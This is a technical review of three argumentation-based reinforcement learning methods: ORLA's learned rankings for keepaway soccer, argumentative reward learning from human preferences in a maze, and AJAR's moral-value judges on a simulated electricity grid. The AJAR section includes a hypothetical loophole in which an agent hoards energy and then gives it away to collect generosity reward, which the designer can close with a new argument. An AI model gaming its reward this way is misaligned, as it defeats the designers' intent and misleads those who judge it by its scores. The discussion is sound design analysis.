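In a master's thesis on ORLA's predecessor, *Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning Using Abstract Argumentation*, Otero Moreira (2022) objects that extraction limits what the framework can explore. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on decision trees, describes a similar "imitation gap", in which copying the best unrestricted policy can be counterproductive because the best readable policy may behave differently. ORLA has no agent to copy and searches for the ranking that performs best in play.

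There are about $2 \times 10^{46}$ ways to order 39 arguments. ORLA treats the construction of a ranking as a reinforcement learning problem in its own right:

- The state is the part of the ranking built so far, which is empty at the start.
- An action appends one of the remaining arguments as the next strongest.
- The reward is zero until all 39 arguments have a rank. The takers then play one match with the finished ranking, and the reward is the length of the match in seconds, with a minus sign.

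A neural network makes the choices. It takes a 39×39 grid of ones and zeros that records which arguments outrank which so far, and outputs a probability for each argument. The program excludes the arguments already ranked and uses those probabilities to draw one of the others at random.

After the match, the program compares the result with a baseline. If the baseline is 11 seconds and the match took 8, all 39 choices become more probable, including those that made no difference. The useful choices stand out only over many matches, because the results are noisy. The standard errors that Otero and colleagues report imply that single matches with the same ranking typically differ from their average by about 4 seconds, while the best learned ranking was only 1 second better than the expert's.

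Early rankings can be so bad that no taker ever goes for the ball. The program therefore stops a match when the keepers haven't passed for 10 seconds, and adds 20 seconds to the match's length as a penalty. After training, the network builds the learned ranking by picking the most probable argument at each step.

### From 39 ranks to one shared strategy

This ranking gives each taker its own strategy. All three put tackling first, but taker 1 then prefers to mark K2, while takers 2 and 3 concentrate on K3 and K4. The expert's ranking is simpler, with one order of five values for all takers.

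Otero and colleagues get a learned ranking of that kind by averaging the scores of the arguments that promote each value. The strongest of the 39 arguments scores 39 points and the weakest scores 1. For example, there are nine "near" arguments, one for each pairing of a taker with a free keeper, and their average score, rounded to a whole number, becomes the rank of the value they promote. The resulting ranks were 36 for "tackle", 25 for "angle", 23 for "near", 14 for "open" and 12 for "far". This is the expert's order, except that "angle" now outranks "near" instead of tying with it.

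The averaging also uses the expert knowledge that the nine "near" arguments belong together. Otero and colleagues think this is why the shared ranking led to better play than the 39 separate ranks it came from. The grouping also makes the problem far smaller. Five values have only 120 possible orders without ties, so a program could have tried them all. Learning would be more useful with more arguments. Otero and colleagues mention the strategy game FreeCiv, for which eleven experts had each written 400 to 800 rules.

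### How the rankings performed

Each team played 1,000 matches on each of three field sizes, including the 40×40 field where the learning teams had trained. The table gives the average match length in seconds, and shorter is better for the takers.

| Takers | 30×30 | 40×40 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORLA, one shared ranking | 7.19 | 8.67 | 13.29 |
| ORLA, 39 separate ranks | 7.13 | 9.23 | 13.71 |
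| Expert's ranking | 7.06 | 9.68 | 13.27 |
| Ordinary learner (SARSA) | 7.28 | 9.14 | 14.99 |
| Ranking extracted with MARLeME | 8.02 | 12.16 | 19.96 |
| Hand-written strategy without arguments | 8.16 | 13.32 | 14.83 |

On the training field, the shared ranking beat the expert's by 10%, far more than chance would explain over this many matches. Its half-second lead over SARSA is less certain, because it is only about twice the standard error. Takers with the extracted ranking needed 3.5 seconds longer than those with the shared ranking, even though both rankings contain the same 39 arguments, which shows how much the order matters.

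On the other two fields, the expert's ranking had the best average, but its lead over the shared ranking was too small to be meaningful. Training therefore saved a second on the field where it took place and nothing elsewhere. SARSA did worse, and on the large field it was 13% slower than the expert's ranking. Otero and colleagues suspect that SARSA had overfitted to the 40×40 field, and they attribute ORLA's robustness to its combining expert knowledge with learning from data. Since the expert's ranking did just as well on the new fields without any training, the robustness probably comes from the expert knowledge.

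It is also unclear why the shared ranking was better on the training field. The shared ranking differs from the expert's only in breaking the tie between "angle" and "near". That tie can leave a taker with no recommendation, and breaking it in either direction would fix this, so the gain may not come from angle being a better guide than distance. Testing a team that ranked "near" above "angle" would have settled the question, but Otero and colleagues report no such test. However, if the ties were the whole problem, breaking them should have helped on the other fields too.

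They also report only one learned ranking, in which the two averages are 2 points apart, and a second training run might have reversed their order. They present ORLA as a tool for discovering strategies, but this overstates the result, since ORLA only broke one tie.

### When the framework is the policy

ORLA reverses the roles of reward and argument. In Gao and Toni's method, the arguments supply part of the reward, and the trained taker no longer needs them. In ORLA, the length of a match is the reward used to train the ranking. The trained taker then acts on the arguments and no longer needs the neural network.

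The main advantage is that the explanations are faithful, meaning they describe the process that produced the decision. If an ORLA taker marks K2, it does so because an argument for marking K2 applied and no stronger argument defeated it, and anyone can retrace the steps. An explanation taken from the extracted model of taker 2 would have been about a different action more than half the time.

This kind of explanation doesn't justify the ranking itself. In Bench-Capon's framework, a ranking expresses what an audience cares about, so one can ask the audience to defend it. ORLA's ranking reflects what made matches shorter in training, and the only reason "angle" outranks "near" is that the takers won the ball sooner that way. A faithful explanation can also be hard to follow, especially when it involves 39 separately ranked arguments rather than five ranked values. Rago and colleagues criticise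 research on argumentation and machine learning for its lack of user studies, and neither of these papers includes one.

Extraction can still help people understand an existing agent. It needs only a log of what the agent did, whereas ORLA needs a simulator or another setting where thousands of bad rankings can do no harm.

### What a ranking cannot add

A missing argument does little harm to Gao and Toni's takers, because they can still discover the action it would have supported. An ORLA taker can take only the actions its arguments support. For example, SARSA takers could learn to send two takers for the ball at once, but no ranking of ORLA's 39 arguments will produce this behavior, even if it would work well, because the "tackle" argument applies only to the taker closest to the ball holder.

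The conditions inside the arguments are also fixed. Gao and Toni count a keeper as "far" if no taker is within a distance of 10, while Otero and colleagues use 15, and ORLA can't learn which threshold is better. It can't remove a harmful argument either, because even the lowest-ranked argument prevails when no other applicable argument conflicts with it. According to the instructions that Otero and colleagues published with their code, the user has to write the arguments and attacks for each new task, then program how to tell from each observation which conditions hold and which arguments apply.

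One way round this is to supply every argument that might be useful. Kazhdan and colleagues did so for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They divided the car's position and velocity into 20 ranges each and generated an argument for each of the three actions in each of the 400 combinations, 1,200 in all. The extracted framework matched the original agent 93% of the time. But only three arguments apply to each combination, and the highest-ranked of them wins, so the ranking is equivalent to a lookup table with 400 entries. It can represent almost any way of driving, but its only reasons for an action are the car's position and velocity. The approach also scales badly, since dividing ten measurements into 20 ranges each would give about ten trillion combinations.

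Other methods let the rules themselves change. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate Q-values by adding up the weights of if-then rules. Their program repeatedly drops the rule with the smallest weight and searches for a better replacement. It matched or outperformed standard deep learning methods in seven classic test environments. Its rules don't attack one another, though, so the method isn't a form of argumentation.

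In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), the agent learns new rules from a person's corrections. If the agent waits at a bridge while someone is drowning, a moral judge can tell it that it should have attempted a rescue because the person was drowning. The program adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules the agent followed. A single comment can supply both an argument and its rank, but only after someone notices the mistake.

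A language model can also write the rules. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has a model propose several rules for allocating scarce resources in the situation at hand, and uses reinforcement learning to train a separate network to choose among them. For public heat warnings, one proposed rule was to issue a warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain for the season. As in ORLA, the learner can only choose between rules it did not write. But the model writes new rules at every step, so no expert can check the full list before training starts.

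## Extending a few human preferences by argumentation in a maze

The soccer systems depend on an expert who can put advice into words. In argumentative reward learning, the method of Ward and colleagues, people only watch two recordings of an agent and say which is better, as in the work of Christiano and colleagues. The recordings serve as the arguments. In a small maze experiment, the method turned 100 human choices into 4,115 training labels, and the extra labels led to better behaviour in three out of four comparisons.

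### The six steps

The agent's task is to find a goal in a square maze with sides of length 1 and randomly generated walls. Each action moves it 0.02 up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. A trajectory is a record of the agent's positions and actions over a number of steps.

1. **Collect trajectories.** An untrained agent produces 100 of them, each 20 steps long, from random starting points.
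2. **Define the attacks.** Two trajectories attack each other if their positions are more than 0.2 apart at any time step. The idea is that dissimilar trajectories "disagree" about the correct behaviour.
3. **Ask a person.** The person watches a short video of two agents following trajectories that attack each other, and picks the better one.
4. **Generalise the answers.** The program finds the preferred extensions, ranks them by the person's choices, and uses the ranking to label every attacking pair.
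5. **Train the reward model** on these labels, with the Bradley–Terry formula.
6. **Train the policy** on the learned reward, with a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the Q-values.

Only steps 2 and 4 use argumentation. To compare two extensions, the program counts the person's choices between members of one and members of the other, and the extension whose members were chosen more often ranks higher. One trajectory is preferable to another if the highest-ranked extension containing it outranks every extension containing the other. Two trajectories that attack each other can't share an extension, so if the ranking has no ties, one of them is always preferable to the other.

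The result is a preference-based framework. Deleting the attacks on preferred trajectories leaves one attack per pair, from the better trajectory to the worse one, and the remaining attacks are the training labels. The method never computes which trajectories the finished framework accepts.

### An example with five trajectories

Suppose five agents move straight up the maze side by side at the same speed, so that the gaps between them stay the same. Their horizontal positions are:

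- A: 0.10
- B: 0.25
- C: 0.40
- D: 0.70
- E: 0.85

A and B are within 0.2 of each other, and so are B and C, and D and E. In each of the other seven pairs, the two attack each other. The preferred extensions are {A, B}, {B, C} and {D, E}.

A person answers two questions, preferring C to A and D to B. The choice of C over A puts {B, C} above {A, B}. The choice of D over B puts {D, E} above both other sets, because B belongs to both. The ranking is therefore {D, E}, then {B, C}, then {A, B}. It labels D and E each as better than A, B and C, and C as better than A, which makes seven labels from two choices. E ranks high only because it is near D, as the person never compared it with anything.

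(The definition also makes B preferable to A, because B belongs to the better extension {B, C}. Since A and B don't attack each other, training ignores this.)

The labels can also contradict the person's own answers. Suppose someone prefers D to each of A, B and C, but prefers B to E. The extension {D, E} then beats each of the others by two choices to one, so the program labels E as better than B. Overriding a single answer is useful if it was a careless click, but if the person had noticed something wrong with E, the program has discarded the most informative answer it received.

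### Extensions as overlapping clusters

Coste-Marquis, Devred and Marquis (2005), in *Symmetric Argumentation Frameworks*, proved that when every attack in Dung's theory is mutual, every conflict-free set of arguments is admissible. This is because each argument attacks its attackers and so defends itself. The preferred extensions are therefore the conflict-free sets to which no argument can be added without creating a conflict, a result that *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) also derives.

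In the maze, a set of trajectories is "conflict-free" if they all stay within 0.2 of one another throughout. A preferred extension is therefore a group of mutually similar trajectories that cannot be enlarged without adding a dissimilar one. This is a form of clustering in which clusters may overlap, as {A, B} and {B, C} do.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues also proved that with mutual attacks every argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. So the attacks never rule out a trajectory, however bad, and only the person's choices separate good trajectories from bad ones. The grounded extension, the cautious alternative, would not help either, because it contains only the trajectories that nothing attacks. The result does make the slow test for membership of a preferred extension unnecessary.

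Ward and colleagues wanted a method that reasons about why people prefer what they do, but their framework doesn't represent those reasons. Its arguments are paths and its attacks are distances. The method adds to the human choices an assumption that similar paths have similar worth, which is often reasonable in a maze. Defence could play a part only if some attacks were one-way. For example, one path might attack another if it reached the same place without hitting a wall.

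### Ties and cycles in the ranking

Counting choices doesn't always produce a ranking, even if the person is perfectly consistent. Suppose nine trajectories form three separate clusters, and the person would rate the trajectories from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| Cluster | Ratings of its members |
|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 9 |
| Y | 1, 6, 8 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 |

Any two clusters give nine comparisons between trajectories. X beats Y by 5 to 4, because the trajectory rated 9 in X beats all three in Y, and the other two in X each beat the one rated 1 in Y. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same score, so the three clusters form a cycle, although the person answered all 27 questions without contradiction.

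Ward and colleagues order the extensions by binary insertion sort, which places each new item by comparing it with the middle of the list sorted so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Because this skips some comparisons (it makes at most 25 of the 45 possible ones for ten extensions), it can miss a cycle. If X is already above Y and Z then beats X, the program stops at the order Z, X, Y without comparing Z with Y. It then labels every member of Z as better than every member of X and Y, and every member of X as better than every member of Y, which makes 13 of the 27 labels wrong.

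Each cluster in this example mixes good and bad paths, which causes the cycle and the wrong labels. With the clusters {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, there would have been no cycle and every label would have been right. A cycle is therefore a useful sign that similarity predicts worth poorly, but a method that only sorts will not detect the cycle.

Ties are probably more common, because the person answers so few of the possible questions. For example, two clusters of six trajectories each could have all 36 pairs between them in conflict. If the person compares 100 random pairs out of 4,115, there is a 41% chance that none of the 36 is among them, which leaves the count at 0 to 0. With 200 comparisons the chance is still 17%. By the definition, neither extension then outranks the other. Ward and colleagues don't explain how the sort handles ties, but it must have broken them, because there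 were 8,230 attacks and exactly half as many labels. An unbroken tie between two attacking trajectories would have left both attacks in place, giving the same pair two opposite labels.

In the runs with simulated answers, the program instead ranks extensions by the sum of their members' returns. This favours large clusters, a bias that averaging the returns would have avoided. For example, ten mediocre trajectories with a return of 5 each total 50, while three good ones with a return of 12 each total 36, so all 30 labels between the two clusters would be the wrong way round.

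### What the experiment found

Ward and colleagues trained eight reward models, four by the method of Christiano and colleagues and four with generalised preferences. The preferences came from simulated answers, from 100 or 200 human choices, or from a repeated cycle of all six steps. They then trained a policy on each reward model three times and recorded the agent's distance from the goal on a scale from 0 to 1.

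The simulated answers came from a reward function that Ward and colleagues designed by hand. The reward is 1 point per step within a distance of 0.3 of the goal and $(1-d)^2$ at a greater distance $d$, minus 0.1 for walking into a wall. They spent about 10 hours designing it and tuning other settings. They also trained policies directly on this reward.

| Source of preferences | Generalised | Training labels | Accuracy | Distance after 5 min | 10 min | 15 min |
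|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hand-designed reward) | – | – | – | 0.725 | 0.654 | 0.646 |
| Simulated answers | no | 4,115 | 0.895 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Simulated answers | yes | 4,115 | 0.954 | 0.766 | 0.675 | 0.746 |
| 100 human choices | no | 100 | 0.798 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 100 human choices | yes | 4,115 | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.632 | 0.689 |
| 200 human choices | no | 200 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 0.900 | 0.926 |
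| 200 human choices | yes | 4,115 | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| Repeated cycle | no | 131 | – | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.762 |
| Repeated cycle | yes | 773 | – | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the reward model predicts the preferred trajectory, so guessing would score about 0.5. Generalising 100 human choices raised accuracy from 0.798 to 0.847. Collecting another 100 choices instead raised it to 0.896, twice the gain. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' labellers, those extra choices would take less than ten minutes. With 200 choices, generalising made practically no difference.

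The highest accuracy after generalising, 0.954 with simulated answers, is the hardest to explain. The ordinary model in that comparison already had a label for all 4,115 pairs, and every label agreed with the designed reward, so generalising could not add labels and could only replace correct ones with incorrect ones. It may still have made the labels easier to learn, since whole clusters now won or lost together. If the test labels were generalised too, the higher score would show only that the model had learned the pattern the procedure created. Ward and colleagues don't specify where the test labels came from.

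Generalising had a clearer effect on behaviour. The reward model trained on 100 choices overfitted. It gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point, so the agent learned only to go down, and all three policies finished 0.969 from the goal. With the generalised labels, the reward model spread its rewards more sensibly over the maze, and the average distance after 15 minutes was 0.689. With 200 choices, generalising reduced the average distance from 0.926 to 0.499. With simulated answers, the improvement was smaller, from 0.841 to 0.746.

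Ward and colleagues point out that distance is an imperfect measure, because the way through a maze may lead away from the goal. An agent stuck in a dead end next to the goal would score better than one halfway along the correct route. They therefore also judged whether the agent moved "meaningfully" through the maze, which is subjective. The designed reward has the same flaw as the distance measure, because it also uses straight-line distance. This may be why policies trained on it ended further from the goal than those trained on 200 generalised human choices, since a person watching the video can see the walls. None of the average distances in the table is below 0.3, where the designed reward reaches its maximum.

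The reward models' accuracy didn't predict their policies' behaviour well either. Three of the models had accuracies between 0.893 and 0.896, but their policies finished at distances of 0.499, 0.841 and 0.926. The most accurate model led to a worse distance than the model with an accuracy of 0.847.

Ward and colleagues trained only one reward model for each row of the table and ran policy training three times with each model. The three runs show how much the results of policy training vary for a given reward model, but not how much the reward models would vary with a different set of 100 trajectories or different human choices. The gain with 100 choices is so large that it probably isn't luck, but a single case can't show how often a similar gain would occur.

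### Repeating the cycle

Ward and colleagues favour argumentation partly because its conclusions are provisional. The system can withdraw them when a person provides new information, which should suit a reward model that keeps learning from people. The repeated-cycle experiment tested this kind of use, and it was the one in which generalising made the result worse.

The first round used random trajectories, and each later round used trajectories from the previous round's policy. All the trajectories in a round had the same starting point, and they grew longer each round. The ordinary version asked about ten random pairs per round, while the generalising version asked only the questions it needed to sort the extensions. After 15 minutes, the ordinary version's policies were 0.762 from the goal on average. All three of the generalising version's policies were 0.969 from it, the same distance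 as the agent that only went down.

Ward and colleagues call this surprising, and caution that the two versions used different trajectories and human answers. The comparison is therefore weak, but there are reasons to expect the method to do badly here. Two agents that start at the same point must move in opposite directions for six steps before they are more than 0.2 apart. While trajectories are short, few of them can attack each other, so there is little to ask about. Later, as the policy settles on one way of behaving, its trajectories become similar again. The remaining differences may matter most for further improvement, but the attack rule treats them as agreement. A wrong label can also affect the policy, and through it the trajectories in the next round.

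In the repeated cycle, the agent's behaviour determines which arguments exist, so a policy that gets stuck stops producing the trajectories that might have corrected it. In contrast, an expert's soccer rules stay the same however the takers play, and the 100 trajectories in the main maze experiment were fixed before training began.

### When similar paths deserve different verdicts

The method is more accurately described as extending human feedback than as replacing it with reasoning, which is how Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*. In the main experiment, a person supplied 100 or 200 choices, without which the program could not have ranked the extensions. The other labels, about 98% of the total when there were 100 choices, rest on similarity. People also supplied the measure of similarity and the threshold of 0.2,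 which Ward and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. The threshold controls how far each answer spreads. If it were 0.1 in the example with five agents, each trajectory would be its own extension, and no answer would spread to a neighbour.

In a maze, similarity fails most obviously when a wall separates two nearby paths. Suppose D's path leads to the goal, and E's, 0.15 away, leads into a dead end on the other side of a wall. The person is right to prefer D to B, but the program then also labels E as better than A, B and C, and all three labels may be wrong. More questions might not reveal the problem, because the program presents and trains on only pairs that attack each other, so nobody ever compares D with E.

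Direction can matter as much as position. Two agents that start at opposite ends of a corridor 0.2 long and walk past each other are never more than 0.2 apart. The attack rule counts them as similar, even though one may be heading for the goal and the other away from it. Outside mazes, a small physical difference can decide whether an action is acceptable. A car that stops just short of a pedestrian follows almost the same path as one that stops slightly too late.

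The rule also produces attacks between trajectories whose agents hardly disagree about the correct behaviour, such as two agents that start in different corners and both head straight for the goal. This was probably common in the experiment. Trajectories that start more than 0.2 apart attack each other whatever the agents do next, and two random points in an empty square of side 1 are that far apart about 89% of the time. An agent that wanders at random for 20 steps typically ends up less than 0.1 from where it started. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of trajectories, 83% attacked each other, so the attacks may have reflected where the agents started more than what they did.

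Asking only about attacking pairs was meant to ensure that the person always compared different behaviours. But 83% of pairs were in conflict, so choosing pairs at random would have given nearly the same questions.

### Other ways to stretch a few labels

Semi-supervised learning, learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, doesn't need argumentation. Three later methods apply it to preferences. Unlike Ward and colleagues' method, all three can leave a doubtful pair out of training.

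*LEASE* (2024) trains a reward model on human labels and then uses it to label more pairs. Errors in these new labels can degrade the reward model, so *LEASE* keeps only the pairs for which the model predicts a preference with high probability. This filters out uncertain labels but not wrong labels predicted with high confidence.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rely on similarity, as Ward and colleagues do, but measure it by degree in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A neural network trained on a large collection of videos turns each clip into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar behaviour. The program then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones and gives each match a strength.

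Suppose a person prefers clip $i$ to clip $j$, and the program compares two new clips, $x$ and $y$, with them. The strengths of the four possible matches add up to 1. If $x$ matches $i$ with strength 0.4 and $j$ with strength 0.1, and $y$ matches them the other way round, the evidence that $x$ is better is $0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$. Dividing this by the largest possible value, 0.25, gives a score of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If all four matches had a strength of 0.25, the score would be 0. The program discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero.

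In Luu and colleagues' experiments, ten labelled pairs were enough to start with, and the program drew 10,000 more pairs for simulated walking tasks and 50,000 more for simulated robot arms. The method outperformed earlier methods with similarly few labels. The ten labels came from a program that knew the true reward, so they contained none of the mistakes people make. The method also worked on real robots.

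*PerSPL* (2026) addresses the problem of repeated rounds. Its first round uses only human labels. Later rounds add machine-made labels but weight the human ones separately, so a large number of machine-made labels need not outweigh them. After each round, the program replaces all the machine-made labels, following a confidence rule, and restarts the reward model from random settings. An early mistake can still influence the new labels, but it doesn't stay in the training data. The machine-made labels are therefore provisional conclusions of the kind Ward and colleagues wanted from argumentation.

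Ward and colleagues presented their method in a recorded talk at a 2022 workshop on human-machine collaboration. They suggested better ways of generalising preferences and a dialogue in which the system would ask people for the most useful information, but no follow-up study appears to have been published. Freedman and colleagues, who include one of the original authors, cite only the 2022 paper for this approach, and *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which also combines arguments with learned preferences, doesn't cite it. Nobody seems to have compared the method with a simpler rule, such as giving each unlabelled pair the label of the most similar pair that a person has judged.

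## Judging agents that turn moral arguments into reward

The maze method learns which behaviour people prefer but does not record why. In *AJAR* (Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues, 2023), people first list the reasons that would count for or against an agent's conduct, such as buying a lot of energy or making a profit. After every action, a program works out which of these arguments stand and converts them into the reward. In experiments on a simulated electricity network, the agents earned high rewards, but those rewards were the only measure of how well they behaved.

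The fullest account of the system is in a thesis by one of its designers, Chaput (2022), *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*, mainly in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

### Four judges for a shared electricity grid

Each learning agent manages the energy of a household, an office or a school. The buildings share a small local grid connected to the national one. At every step, an agent decides how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from its own storage, store, give away, buy and sell. Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) had already used this simulator in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, with judges built on logic rules.

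There is one judging agent, or judge, for each of four moral values:

- **Security of supply:** a building should get the energy it needs for comfort.
- **Affordability:** it should not pay too much.
- **Inclusiveness:** comfort should be similar across buildings.
- **Environmental sustainability:** buildings should trade little with the national grid.

Chaput has agents judge actions rather than prescribe them because nobody knows the best action in advance. An action that is nearly perfect now might lead to situations where only bad actions are left. Judging afterwards whether an action respected a value is easier, and reinforcement learning can then work out the long-term consequences.

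### From facts to a reward

A designer gives each judge its own graph of arguments. Every argument has a condition, such as "consumed at least 20% more than the average", and a role. A "pro" supports the verdict that the action respected the judge's value, a "con" opposes it, and a neutral argument only attacks others. After each action, the judge goes through four steps:

1. It checks every condition against the current state, which includes what the other agents did.
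2. It removes the arguments whose conditions are false, along with their attacks.
3. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
4. It counts the pros and cons in that extension. The reward is $\frac{\text{pros}}{\text{pros}+\text{cons}}$, or ½ if there are none of either.

An aggregation function then combines the judges' rewards into one number for the learner. In Alcaraz's general definition, this function also takes the reward for the agent's task as input, but the smart-grid experiments used only the four judges' rewards.

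Chaput chose the grounded extension partly because it is fast to compute. The larger version of the simulator has 101 learning agents, so the judges have to evaluate 404 graphs at every step.

The following affordability judge is a simplified example that combines arguments from Chaput's thesis:

| Argument | Condition | Role | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| surplus | the household earned more than it spent | pro | – |
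| no-purchase | it bought no energy | pro | – |
| bought | it bought a lot of energy | con | – |
| comfort | its residents are comfortable | neutral | bought |
| excess | it consumed at least 20% more than the average | con | comfort |
| shortage | it had been short of energy for several hours | neutral | excess |

Suppose a household bought a lot of energy, made its residents comfortable, consumed 25% more than the average, still earned a surplus and had not been short of energy. The judge removes "no-purchase" and "shortage". Nothing attacks "excess", so it stands and defeats "comfort", the only attacker of "bought". The grounded extension is {surplus, bought, excess}, which contains one pro and two cons, so the reward is 1/3.

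If the same household had been short of energy, "shortage" would defeat "excess". That would restore "comfort", which would then defeat "bought". The extension would be {surplus, comfort, shortage}, with one pro and no cons, so the reward would be 1. "Shortage" doesn't count towards the score, but it removes one con directly and the other through "comfort".

The real affordability graph works similarly. In an example from the thesis's appendix, *Argumentation graphs*, good comfort and a positive payoff both defeat the objection that a household has bought a lot of energy. Two of the graph's three pros stand and none of its cons do, so the formula gives 1.

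### What the counting formula rewards

The reward depends on how finely the designer divides up the reasons. If the judge in the example also had a pro called "profit", with the same condition as "surplus", the first household would have two pros and two cons, and its reward would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 even though its behavior had not improved.

Designers can also use near-duplicates deliberately. Chaput gives a judge separate arguments for consuming 10%, 20% and 30% more than the average, so an agent consuming 27% more activates the first two. If these arguments are cons and one pro also stands, the reward falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as the agent passes the three thresholds. If no pro stands, the reward is 0 from the first threshold onwards, so an agent that cuts its excess from 35% to 12% still gets 0.

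An action with one pro and no cons scores 1, and so does an action with ten pros and no cons. An agent therefore has no reason to do more than satisfy the easiest pro and avoid the cons. The value of ½ for an empty count can also mislead the agent. The household that scored 1/3 would have scored higher, at ½, with an action to which none of the judge's arguments applied.

Chaput recognises that the formula can't distinguish three pros from four and tests several alternatives. The table shows four of the functions for a judge whose full graph contains four pros and four cons. "Simple" is the formula above.

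| Arguments that stand | simple | diff | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 pro | 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1 |
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 pro, 2 cons | 0.33 | −0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 4 cons | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |

"Diff" subtracts the share of all possible cons that stand from the share of all possible pros that stand. "Grad" rescales this difference to run from 0 to 1. Both reward every additional pro, but an agent can't reach 1 if two of the pros are incompatible. "Offset" is $(1+\text{pros})/(1+\text{cons})$, capped at 1, so it equals 1 whenever there are at least as many pros as cons. A fifth function, "ratio", uses the largest number of arguments that have stood together so far, so the same conduct can earn less later in training.

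The choice of formula also affects Chaput's main reason for using attacks, which is that they make loopholes easy to close. Suppose an agent hoards energy one hour to give it away the next and earn a reward for generosity. Its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, an odd pattern from which the designer could learn little about the cause. A log of the arguments would show "stored too much" and "gave a lot" alternating. The designer could then add an argument that applies after hoarding and attacks "gave a lot".

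This case is hypothetical, and the repair might not change the reward under the simple formula. If another pro still stands and no con does, the reward is 1 with or without the generosity argument. To change it, the new argument would have to be a con as well. According to the AJAR software's documentation, the activation rates in its log count how often an argument was in the grounded extension, so we can't tell from them whether "gave a lot" was false or was true but defeated.

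### What the combined reward hides

Each value has a separate graph, so an argument about ecology can't attack one about affordability. This lets designers add or remove a value without reworking the other graphs. AJAR leaves conflicts between values to the aggregation function, which receives only numbers, whereas Bench-Capon's frameworks would settle them by ranking the values. The 2021 paper suggested using argumentation to resolve conflicts between judges, but AJAR uses it only within each judge.

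The separation is also incomplete. In the real affordability graph, good comfort excuses buying energy, although comfort is for the security-of-supply judge to evaluate. The designer has already traded off two values inside one graph, and comfort influences the combined reward twice.

The simplest aggregation is the average. Chaput (2023), in the talk *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, gives an example that shows what it loses. Three actions have these expected returns for four values:

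- first action: 3, 4, 3.5, 3
- second action: 1, 2, 3.5, 3
- third action: 5, 3, 2.5, 3

The first is at least as good as the second for every value. Choosing between the first and the third depends on which values matter more, but both average 3.375, so a learner given only the averages cannot detect the dilemma.

Taking the minimum of the judges' rewards instead makes the agent work on whichever value it respects least, but Chaput found that one badly designed graph can then block all learning. For example, if the affordability judge never gives more than 0.2, improvements on the other three values don't change the reward.

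Chaput's remedy picks one judge's reward at random, with a probability proportional to its distance from 1. For rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, those distances are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, so the lowest reward has a 75% chance of selection. But a reward of 1 has no chance, so the learner can sometimes earn more on average by behaving worse. If there are two judges, and one always gives 0.2 while the other gives 1, the learner always receives 0.2. If it behaves slightly worse and the second judge gives 0.8, it receives 0.2 four times out of five and 0.8 otherwise, an average of 0.32. The formula is also undefined when every judge gives 1, because it divides zero by zero.

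A task reward adds another conflict. Suppose the system averages four judges' rewards, up to 1 each, with a task reward of up to 5. An agent that satisfies every judge but fails at the task gets $4/5 = 0.8$, while one that violates all four values but succeeds at the task gets $5/5 = 1$. Alcaraz calls AJAR's aggregation largely arbitrary. He accepts such trade-offs in ethics but not for norms that an agent has to obey, and his later system keeps violations separate from the reward.

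In the next part of the thesis, Chaput instead sent the learner all four rewards separately. The user states what level of each value is acceptable, which helps the agent recognise dilemmas. When one arises, the user chooses between the alternatives. To avoid asking too often, the agent reuses that choice in similar situations, for example at the same time of day with a similar amount of energy available. Chaput tested this with fictitious user profiles.

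### The smart-grid experiments

Chaput ran the argument-based judges on a small grid with 20 households and 5 offices, and on a larger one with 80 households and 20 offices. Each grid also had a school. The buildings' energy needs followed either a full year or an average day. In some runs, all four judges were active throughout. In others, only the affordability judge was active at first, and the other three joined at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000. In the rest, all four were active at first, and three dropped out at those steps. Changing the judges tested whether the agents could adapt when a society's moral expectations change.

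The learners used two algorithms that Chaput had developed earlier, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM. Both sort continuous observations and actions into groups, so the agent can keep its Q-values in a table. Each scenario had ten runs, and the score was the agents' average reward.

The agents scored above 0.9 with every judgement function, aggregation function and scenario. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM in most cases. The judgement functions "simple", "grad" and "offset" led to slightly higher scores than the other two. Chaput concludes that the rewards vary enough with behaviour for the agents to learn from them.

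That last difference is weak evidence about conduct, because each function was used to score the agents trained with it. "Grad" always gives a higher number than "diff" for the same conduct, unless the conduct is perfect. "Offset" would give 1 to an agent to which no arguments ever applied.

The scores with the minimum are more informative. If the lowest of the four rewards averages more than 0.9, each judge's reward must average more than 0.9 too, so the agents weren't sacrificing one value for another. With "diff", over 90% of each judge's pros must also have stood on average. But such high scores suggest that the four graphs were easy to satisfy together, in which case the experiments hardly tested what happens when values conflict.

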